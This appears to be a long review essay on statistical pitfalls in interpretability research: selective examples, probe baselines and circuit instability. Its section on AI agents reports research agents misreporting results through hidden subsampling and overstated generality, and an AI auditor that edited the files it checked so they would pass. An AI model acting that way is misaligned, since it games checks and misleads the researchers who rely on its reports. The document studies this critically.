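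Suppose a model uses a tidy mechanism on half of all prompts and a diffuse one on the other half. Suppose also that the tool gives a readable graph for 45% of the tidy cases and 5% of the diffuse ones. It then succeeds on 25% of prompts overall (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05), which matches the disclosed figure. But 90% of the readable graphs (0.225 / 0.25) show the tidy mechanism. Even a reader who saw every readable graph would think the model almost always uses the tidy mechanism, when it does so on only half of prompts.

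Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools". They are right, but they don't give the direction or size of the bias, so readers can't use the warning to adjust an estimate. The bias is most likely towards mechanisms that involve few features and don't depend on why the model attended to a particular word, because the method handles those best.

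It helps more that the researchers chose labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Otherwise, after suppressing a group of features and seeing Haiku answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", they could have named the group "say a capital" and counted the result as a successful prediction. But they already knew the prompt and the answer when they chose the labels, so their reading of the graph itself could still be biased. Someone who has just read a sentence about Dallas is more likely to see a feature for Texan law and government as simply "Texas". Labels from someone who had not seen the prompt would avoid this bias.

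Lindsey and colleagues also tried to run their validation experiments only after they had decided that a case was interesting. This matters for the existence claims because, if they kept to this order, they did not choose the Dallas prompt for its successful interventions, and the 55% chance of at least one accident among 40 prompts does not apply. The order fully protects against such accidents only if researchers also report the promising cases that failed validation.

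Researchers make the last selection when they draw the figure. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, while the published diagram has a few labelled boxes. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group the features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed, so they did it by hand. They say they sometimes group features "depending on the facet which is important for the claim" they are making. A diagram made this way will tend to look like the claim it illustrates, which is another reason to judge the claim by the interventions rather than by how natural the diagram looks.

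The figures also leave out parts of the computation that researchers find dull. Lindsey and colleagues write that a large share of the active features on a typical prompt do something obvious, such as registering that an addition problem is about numbers. These features are necessary for the answer, but they don't explain how the model arrives at one number and not another. Omitting them makes the diagram easier to follow, but also makes the computation look smaller than it was. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive versions of their graphs, so readers can check what the simplified figures omit, but readers can't do this for the prompts that yielded no satisfying insight.

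### Early warnings and common practice

Leavitt and Morcos warned in 2020 that inspecting pictures by eye can lead to cherry-picking, "intentionally or unintentionally", and can act as a Rorschach test in which researchers see what they already believe. Their main example was the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues had replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that several methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges important too, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they had anything to do with the network.

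If a method's output looks plausible regardless of what the model does, choosing examples that look right makes it more misleading, because this selects for agreement with the viewer's expectations. A strange-looking output may be accurate, because the model itself may be doing something strange.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where any example falls in a distribution, so that readers can see whether it is typical or extreme. For a worked example, this could mean reporting how strongly the key feature was active on the chosen prompt compared with 1,000 similar ones. They also argue that proving something exists is usually a weak result, unless there was strong evidence against its existence, and they prefer hypotheses about what will happen if researchers change part of the network. The exception covers some of the best worked examples, which overturn a confident expectation, but gives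 less support to examples that confirm what everyone already assumed.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, measured how often researchers relied on examples alone. They found 312 papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% tested the explanations on people. The share with only anecdotal evidence was falling. An earlier survey of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found that only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, though Nauta and colleagues caution that their choice of conferences may explain part of the difference between the two surveys.

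A statistic is not always better evidence than a single example. The papers most often measured coherence, which includes how well an explanation agrees with what people already know about the subject. Measuring coherence favors explanations that match expectations, as choosing plausible examples does, but across a whole dataset. Nauta and colleagues list coherence separately from correctness, which is whether the explanation is true of the model.

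Percentages about the literature also depend on which papers a survey includes. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that 0.7% of papers had evidence from a human evaluation, while Nauta and colleagues found 22%. The lower figure covers all the papers returned by a broad database search, whereas Nauta and colleagues counted only new methods presented at leading conferences.

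Neither survey is a good guide to current research on circuits, where interventions are routine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early studies of single neurons as largely manual and qualitative, and reports recent calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

### Selection by AI agents

AI agents now carry out interpretability studies too, and they can select examples without anyone noticing. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 30 pieces of interpretability research by running their code, and compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Ten of the pieces were written by people, and the other 20 were produced by an AI agent, ten as replications of published work and ten as answers to open questions.

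In one replication, the research agent had to find the circuit a model uses to predict acronyms. It reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, based on logit correlation. The auditor repeated the evaluation three times and obtained 0.72. The scores differed because a line in the agent's code restricted the calculation to the first 20 examples, which the agent's report did not mention. The human expert who checked the same work found nothing wrong.

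Using only the first 20 entries made the circuit look slightly worse, so the agent was evidently not choosing flattering examples and may have been saving time. But readers would have taken the score as a result for the whole dataset, and the first 20 entries of a file can easily differ from the rest, for instance if someone sorted it. A similar shortcut could just as well raise the score.

Another agent made its result look more general than it was. In a study of how models handle instructions in several languages, it reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron, but this value came from the translation task alone, not an average over all the tasks. A human expert caught this, but the auditor missed it. Elsewhere, an agent replicating the work on indirect object identification concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's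 performance.

The audit was small, with one human reviewer for each piece of research, and the three reviewers had co-written the study. In early runs, the auditor sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, until Bai and colleagues tightened its instructions. These cases show that agents can select and misreport results, but not how often they do so.

Automation also increases the number of unreported attempts that can precede a published example. At the one to two hours per graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe, a person would need a week or two to study 40 prompts. An agent might get through 400. A mechanism that operates on only 1% of prompts would then have a 98% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99^400), so one published success would be almost no evidence that the mechanism is common.

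An agent's attempts are easier to count than a person's. Someone who tries prompts informally may keep no record of the ones that failed, whereas an agent can save its plan, its code and every intermediate result. This record helps only if reviewers look at it. When Bai and colleagues stopped the auditor from running the code, or let it read only the final report, its agreement with the human experts fell from above 80% to about 45% on average.

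## What dataset averages measure and what they miss

Selection effects mostly disappear when researchers draw inputs at random and count every result. Unlike a worked example, the resulting statistic also lets them estimate how often something happens, measure how far chance could have shifted that estimate, and compare it with what a trivial explanation would produce.

Patel and colleagues found features for the intermediate step on 99 of 100 two-step questions. If those questions were a random sample from a larger set, the frequency in that set would probably be between 95% and 100%. With ten successes on ten questions, the range would be about 70% to 100%. For a mean, such as an average patching effect, the usual measure of sampling error is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number, so halving the error takes four times as many prompts.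 Neither calculation accounts for bias in how the questions or prompts were chosen, and Patel and colleagues wrote their own questions.

A baseline can change how impressive a result looks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's probe for GPT-2 small's errors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.929, against 0.5 for guessing. But most of those errors were on sentences about keys, and a rule that only checks for the word "keys" would score about 0.84. The probe probably detected something beyond that word, but much less than the comparison with guessing suggests.

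### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe needs its own baseline because it is also a trained model. With enough data, a flexible probe can learn a task that the language model never learned.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that labelled each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task the probe's selectivity.

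| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP does nearly as well on random labels. It could therefore have memorized the real labels too, though this doesn't prove that it did, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

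Control tasks have problems of their own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, so a probe needs context to label it correctly. In a control task the word always has the same label, and the best strategy is pure memorization. The control therefore measures a different skill from the one the real task needs. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), selectivity contradicted the study's other tests. A method that obtains labels by prompting the language model reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one, which made it the least selective probe in the study. One likely reason is that a model's activations identify the word, which is enough to determine its fixed control label.

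Selectivity is still a useful warning sign. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applied it to more recent language models, using probes for a word's dictionary form and inflection. In English, linear probes were at least as selective as MLPs in most models and layers, but in Turkish the MLPs were more selective for several model families. This supports the common preference for linear probes. A linear probe that is both accurate and selective is reasonable evidence that the information is present in an easily accessible form.

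### Readable information the model does not use

Improving the probe cannot show whether the model uses the information. A model may carry it as a by-product of computing something else.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) investigated this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using a task where they knew what information was relevant. They trained two-layer models with one attention head per layer on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To choose a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. It could also track depth, the number of brackets open at each point, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in ([{}]).

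On the harder versions of the task, probes could read depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true values, but ablating the directions the probes relied on did not lower the models' accuracy. When the researchers stopped the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

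Even so, calling the depth information "unused" may be too strong. Further interventions suggested that the second layer uses these directions to compute where to attend, although the models could still do the task without them. Sharma and colleagues also caution that their models are tiny and that the task depends on finding a single token, which may favour this kind of result.

The same issue arises in full-sized language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a factual statement is true. Earlier work had shown that the probe's direction as a whole affects such models' answers, so they asked which parts of it matter. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small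 changes to each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then instructed the model to answer deceptively, ablated groups of features and counted how often its answer changed:

| Features ablated | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13–27% |
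| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The researchers chose the features in the top row partly for their influence on the answer, so one would expect these to do best. When they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Features selected for both their activity and their alignment with the probe changed 17.6% of answers. A large weight on a barely active feature contributes little, so some of the original gap came from ranking features by the probe's weights alone. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that researchers cannot tell which features a model uses just by inspecting a probe's weights.

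Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models with better grammar-probe scores also make fewer grammatical mistakes, as they might if they rely on the structure that probes extract. The researchers gave 32 models 67,000 pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and checked which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. None of the three kinds of grammar probe significantly predicted overall accuracy. The standard one accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models.

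Two of the probes did predict accuracy on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself". But a control probe trained on similarities in word meaning correlated strongly with performance on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation of this kind means little. With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship. A comparison between models also can't rule out that an individual model uses the structure.

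A probe can also be more accurate than the model it reads. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) includes tests of subject control, the grammatical pattern in sentences such as "Mary promised John to leave", where Mary is the one leaving. In a model with 14 billion parameters, a probe reached 100% accuracy while the model's own answers were right 79.2% of the time. Some models use more of what a probe can read than others do. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers relations between a concept and the broader one it belongs to. In two Llama models, researchers could read these relations relatively well and change the models' predictions by editing them. In Qwen3 14B, they could often read the relations, but editing them had little effect.

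High accuracy on new inputs, together with good selectivity, supports the claim that a simple classifier can recover the property from a model's activations on inputs of that kind. Sometimes that is enough, as with a probe that predicts errors, which is useful as long as the correlation holds, even if the model doesn't use the same information. But to claim that a model uses a property, such as the truth of a statement or the rhyme it will write at the end of the next line, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

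### How patching effects become a circuit

Patching does change the activations, but researchers usually average its effects too. To find a circuit automatically, they typically proceed in three steps:

1. For each prompt, they measure how much the output changes when one connection between two components carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
2. They average these changes over all the prompts, which gives the connection a score.
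3. They keep the connections with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and call the result a circuit.

The average in step 2 combines how often a connection matters with how large its effect is. A score of 0.5 could mean an effect of 0.5 on every prompt, or an effect of 5 on one prompt in ten and none on the rest. A connection that raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half scores zero, so step 3 discards it.

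Measuring every connection's effect directly in GPT-2 small would take about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts, because the model has 32,491 connections and each needs two runs per prompt. Researchers therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how much the output changes with a small change in an activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted input and the clean one.

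### Circuits that change with the sample

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers should treat a circuit found this way as an estimate with an error. When they measured the effects directly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

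An average over many prompts can be fairly precise despite this variation, but in step 3 a small error can determine whether a connection is kept or dropped. Suppose two connections have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the circuit has room for only one. If the standard deviation is half the mean and the errors are independent, the weaker connection will have the higher average in about 23% of samples of 100 prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, this rises to 36%. A circuit with many connections near the cut-off will therefore change from sample to sample.

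Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the dataset changes, using three models and three tasks. They used the bootstrap to make 100 new datasets, drawing prompts at random from the original so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each dataset with EAP-IG and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 connections each would mean 72 shared connections. When they generated fresh datasets instead, the average was 0.790, or 88 shared connections.

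The difference between these two figures is puzzling because the bootstrap is supposed to imitate fresh sampling, so it should give a similar result for datasets of the same size and kind. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust, but freshly generated datasets contain sampling noise too. Unless there is a better explanation, 0.561 is probably a pessimistic guide to how much a circuit would change on new data.

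Both averages also cover very different cases. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the researchers found the same circuit every time. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task that requires choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, the average bootstrap overlap was 0.33. The researchers tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight model and task combinations they report figures for, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets that standard.

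Larger samples reduce sampling error, but they don't remove the effect of the researchers' choices. On the same year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues obtained a circuit of 28 connections with some settings and a circuit of 10 with others. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits shared only three connections, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts. Similar behavioural scores are therefore weak evidence that two analyses have found the same mechanism.

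The variation is limited, however. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small while changing many settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 91.5% of them. Some of the instability may therefore come from minor connections around a more stable core. The Jaccard index would not show this because it counts every connection equally.

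Better estimates of the effects can also help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the instability to the way EAP-IG calculates its scores. It multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, which goes wrong if the activation changes most when the output isn't responding to it. An example from their proof has three equal steps between the corrupted input and the clean one:

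| Step | Change in activation | Gradient | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The total effect is 2/3. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total change of 5/3 and gets 10/9, so it would rank this connection above another whose true effect is 1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient by the change within each step and adds the results, which gives the correct 2/3.

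To test the method, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They did this separately for each template, because models use different circuits for different templates. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and often more. A method could achieve high overlap by choosing the same connections for every task, so the researchers also checked faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, but not consistently better. Another researcher with new prompts is more likely to find the same circuit with CEAP than with EAP-IG.

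### Circuits that are faithful only on average

Researchers then usually judge a finished circuit by another average, its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the full model's mean logit difference. In 2024, Miller and colleagues calculated this percentage for each prompt separately. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and some prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit performs the task faithfully on average, "but not for many single data points". A circuit for completing Python function documentation showed similarly large variation.

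There are two ways to combine such results into one percentage:

ratio of means = mean(circuit's difference) / mean(full model's difference)

mean of ratios = mean(circuit's difference / full model's difference)

Wang and colleagues used the ratio of means. Miller and colleagues found that the mean of ratios gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit. Two invented examples, with two prompts each, show how the methods can disagree and how both can mislead:

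| | One weak response | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit differences | 4 and 0.1 | 4 and 4 |
| Circuit's logit differences | 3.6 and 0.5 | 8 and 0 |
| Score on each prompt | 90% and 500% | 200% and 0% |
| Ratio of means | 100% | 100% |
| Mean of ratios | 295% | 100% |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.4 | 4 |

In the example with one weak response, the circuit is off by 0.4 on both prompts. That is a tenth of the full model's 4 on the first prompt but four times its 0.1 on the second, so the second prompt scores 500% and pulls the mean of ratios up to 295%. In the example with cancelling errors, both methods give 100%, although the circuit is wrong on both prompts. The full model makes the correct name about 55 times as probable as the wrong one (e^4 ≈ 55). The circuit makes it about 3,000 times as probable on one prompt and makes the two names equally probable on the other.

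In a 2026 reply to Miller and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argue that the variation between prompts is "largely benign" because extreme scores mostly come from dividing by a number close to zero. For example, a circuit that gives a logit difference of 3 where the full model gives 0.015 scores 20,000%. To check whether averaging had produced a circuit that suited some prompts better than others, they also found a separate circuit for each prompt, and the extreme scores remained. The prompts with the worst percentages were generally those on which the full model responded weakly, and the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

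They also suggest, based on their measurements, that circuits do relatively badly when the response is weak because the most important connections contribute much less on such prompts, while the contributions of minor connections change little. Suppose the connections in a circuit contribute 3.6 on one prompt and those outside it contribute 0.4. The circuit then accounts for 90% of the response. On a weaker prompt the contributions might be 0.2 and 0.3, so the circuit accounts for only 40%, even though the contribution it omits has fallen from 0.4 to 0.3.

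Giving weak responses less weight loses little if researchers want to explain how the model usually reaches a confident answer. But if they want to know why the model hesitates or makes mistakes, they need to study the weak responses, and the circuit may leave out most of what matters in those cases.

Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of means because it gives less weight to prompts with weak responses. It also matches how researchers choose connections, by averaging their effects over prompts. This resolves the example with one weak response, where the 295% is an artefact of the division. But in the example with cancelling errors, neither denominator is close to zero, and the ratio of means is still 100% for a circuit that fails on both prompts. Near-zero denominators therefore explain scores in the tens of thousands of percent well, but they less obviously explain the wide spread in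 the middle half of Miller and colleagues' results, where they should be less common.

Scores for single prompts can also mislead, because a circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 connections came within 27% of the model's response. With more connections, the error rose to about 80 times the response before it fell again. A close match on many prompts is much less likely to be a coincidence, provided that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. They cannot cancel in the mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error. This gap is 0.4 in the example with one weak response and 4 in the example with cancelling errors. Researchers could report it beside the ratio of means, along with the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model favor different answers.

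## When an average merges different mechanisms

Suppose a model solves half the prompts in a dataset with mechanism A and the other half with mechanism B. Four connections matter, and patching measures how much each adds to the logit difference:

| Connection | Effect on A prompts | Effect on B prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

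A researcher who keeps the three connections with the largest averages gets d, a and b. This leaves out c, although no other connection has an effect on any prompt larger than c's largest effect. It also puts a and b in the same circuit, although the model never uses them together, so the circuit doesn't describe what the model does on any prompt.

The usual faithfulness score would not reveal the mistake. If the effects add up, the full model's logit difference is 2.6 on A prompts and 0.6 on B prompts, with a mean of 1.6. The circuit gives 1.6 on every prompt, so the ratio of means is 100%, although the circuit recovers 62% of the response on A prompts and 267% on B prompts. Averaging the effects' absolute values would detect c, but it would still rank a and b equally.

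Averaging can leave a rare mechanism out of the circuit entirely. If only 10% of prompts use B, the averages become 0.9 for a, 0.8 for c, 0.6 for d and 0.1 for b, and the circuit of a, c and d is exactly mechanism A. This circuit recovers 96% of the mean logit difference, but its logit difference on B prompts is −0.4, so it gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one on every B prompt.

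### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues produced this kind of merger on purpose. They chose tasks that a model appears to solve in different ways, mixed the prompts and looked for a single circuit. One task was adding two numbers. Another was entity binding, in which the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, then has to name the object in one of the boxes. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts at a time, and kept 5% of the model's connections. The circuits had these faithfulness scores on new prompts:

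| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The single-task circuits are almost useless on each other's prompts, yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It therefore works on both tasks because it is mostly the two circuits side by side, not a third mechanism that handles both. The model has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for both. A much smaller circuit might have favoured one task.

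Merging is common but doesn't always happen. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every EAP-IG circuit from an even mixture scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. With the cruder method, EAP, Rai and colleagues saw the same pattern in seven of nine combinations. In one of the exceptions, the two single-task circuits already worked moderately well on each other's prompts, so there was little to merge. In the other, which paired arithmetic with entity binding, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic and 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only arithmetic.

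The researchers also varied the proportions. In GPT-2 small, they mixed indirect object identification with sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. Once indirect object prompts made up 30% of the mixture, the circuit performed 88% as well on them as a dedicated circuit, and at 40% it performed equally well. Averaging can therefore preserve a mechanism that only a minority of the prompts use.

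### Variants of one task

A model may use different mechanisms for inputs that people count as one task, which is called mechanistic diversity. Researchers are more likely to merge these mechanisms unknowingly than those for clearly different tasks, such as arithmetic and entity binding. To look for mechanistic diversity, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. For example, they used three people instead of two, replaced "Mary" and "John" with "Person X" and "Person Y", or asked about the eighth box in a list instead of the first.

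They found a circuit for each variant and then ran transfer tests. To test a circuit from variant *i* on variant *j*, they calculated how far it fell short of *j*'s own circuit:

shortfall = faithfulness of *j*'s circuit on *j* − faithfulness of *i*'s circuit on *j*

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation they got by resampling the test prompts, typically 5.6 percentage points. Counting each model separately, they compared 136 pairs of variants:

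| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the 136 pairs transferred both ways. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, and many of those compare one position in a list with another, so this fraction does not estimate how common mechanistic diversity is. Sequence completion had no transfer failures.

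The seven pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's prompts are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The pairing of names with letters failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on prompts with letters, while the circuit for letters scored 0.83. On prompts with names, the circuit for letters scored 0.60 and the circuit for names scored 0.73.

Some of the other failures are less convincing. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, and the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failed transfer, although 0.96 is closer than 1.08 to the full model's score of 1. Another transfer failed by only 0.6 percentage points.

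The threshold also allows for chance in the choice of test prompts but not in the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which Méloux and colleagues showed can change a circuit considerably. A useful control would find circuits on two halves of the same variant and test whether each falls short on the other half. Rai and colleagues did compare the connections of such half-sample circuits, which had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. For pairs of different variants, the median overlap was 0.54 when the circuits transferred both ways, 0.55 when they transferred only one way and 0.45 when they failed both ways. Overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether each works on the other's variant.

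### Sorting the prompts first

If averaging merges mechanisms, researchers can try to separate the prompts before they average. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version has four steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate the effect of every connection.
2. List the connections with the largest effects, stopping when they account for 99% of the total.
3. Compress each prompt's list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group similar prompts.
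4. Find a circuit for each group separately, using any existing method.

In the four-connection example, A prompts would have the list a, c, d and B prompts the list b, c, d. The algorithm should put them in separate groups, and averaging within each group would then give the right circuit, including c. But the lists record only which connections matter, not the direction of their effects. If two mechanisms used the same connections in opposite directions, their lists would be identical, and averaging would cancel the effects as before.

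Given a mixture of indirect object and sequence completion prompts for GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Each group's circuit worked on its own task and scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers split the same prompts at random, the circuits worked on both tasks, so the separation did not come merely from using smaller groups.

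Results within a task were weaker. For the seven pairs that had failed to transfer either way, at least 87% of prompts landed in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The groups' circuits clearly covered different variants in four of these pairs, while random splits showed a boundary in two. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues also had to specify the number of variants, because the algorithm's automatic choice split the prompts into too many groups. Someone exploring an unfamiliar task would not know that number. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses to test, and these results don't support much more than that.

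### Circuits that follow the template

Franco and colleagues avoid the initial averaging by tracing each prompt separately. Their indirect object prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders of names. In the ABBA order, the sentence mentions the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave ... to", answer "Mary"), and in the BABA order it mentions the subject first. Their circuits for GPT-2 small clustered by the order of the names.

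Wording made no visible difference to the circuits in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, an open model built for research, the circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording. The same change to a prompt can therefore affect one model and not another, so reading the prompts is not enough to tell which variations matter.

In GPT-2 small, one of the name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, uses different information on BABA and ABBA prompts. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover head responds to this signal and copies "Kelly". On ABBA prompts the right name comes first, so that signal would mark the wrong name, and the head relies on more general signs of repeated or parallel structure.

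These descriptions are tentative, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In a sample of GPT-2 small's signals, 63% had labels that matched the passages where the signal was strongest better than they matched random passages. The method also doesn't trace what led an MLP block to produce a signal.

They also have a good way of summarizing a cluster, which is to pick the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others instead of averaging them all. This representative is always a circuit from a real prompt, so it could never combine a and b from the four-connection example. It is a worked example selected using a statistic, but a single representative can't show how much the cluster varies.

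Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. They used CEAP to find a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The overlap within groups means that the difference between groups is not just noise from tracing one prompt at a time. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks, indirect object identification and choosing a later year.

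Wu and colleagues conclude from this that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", since people can phrase a task in countless ways. This would also make it risky to control a model through a task circuit. In one of their examples, they tried to encourage plural verbs on one prompt by patching a circuit taken from another, but this encouraged singular verbs instead.

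A task with countless templates may still involve only a few circuits. GPT-2 small's agreement templates formed only two groups. If new templates kept falling into those groups, two circuits might cover the task. Researchers could test this by adding templates and checking whether the number of groups levels off. If it keeps rising, the pessimistic conclusion becomes much stronger.

Training might produce models that use a single circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues examined models in which training had forced most weights to zero. Other researchers had found that this kind of training produces smaller task circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, to a similar extent for one of the two datasets, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for separate algorithms.

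Wu and colleagues also suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition. This definition would be useful if researchers could predict which task a new prompt belongs to, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

### Different connections, same computation

Circuits can share few connections and still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues showed this with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and should answer with the sixth. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used four frequency bands, matched for word length, and a control condition that drew on all four.

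They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in total. They used ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes each one that barely affects the output.

The circuits differed slightly by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. A researcher who extracted only one circuit per band would have seen an overlap of about 0.37 and might have concluded that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms. Repeating the extraction within a band shows that most of the difference between circuits is unrelated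 to word frequency.

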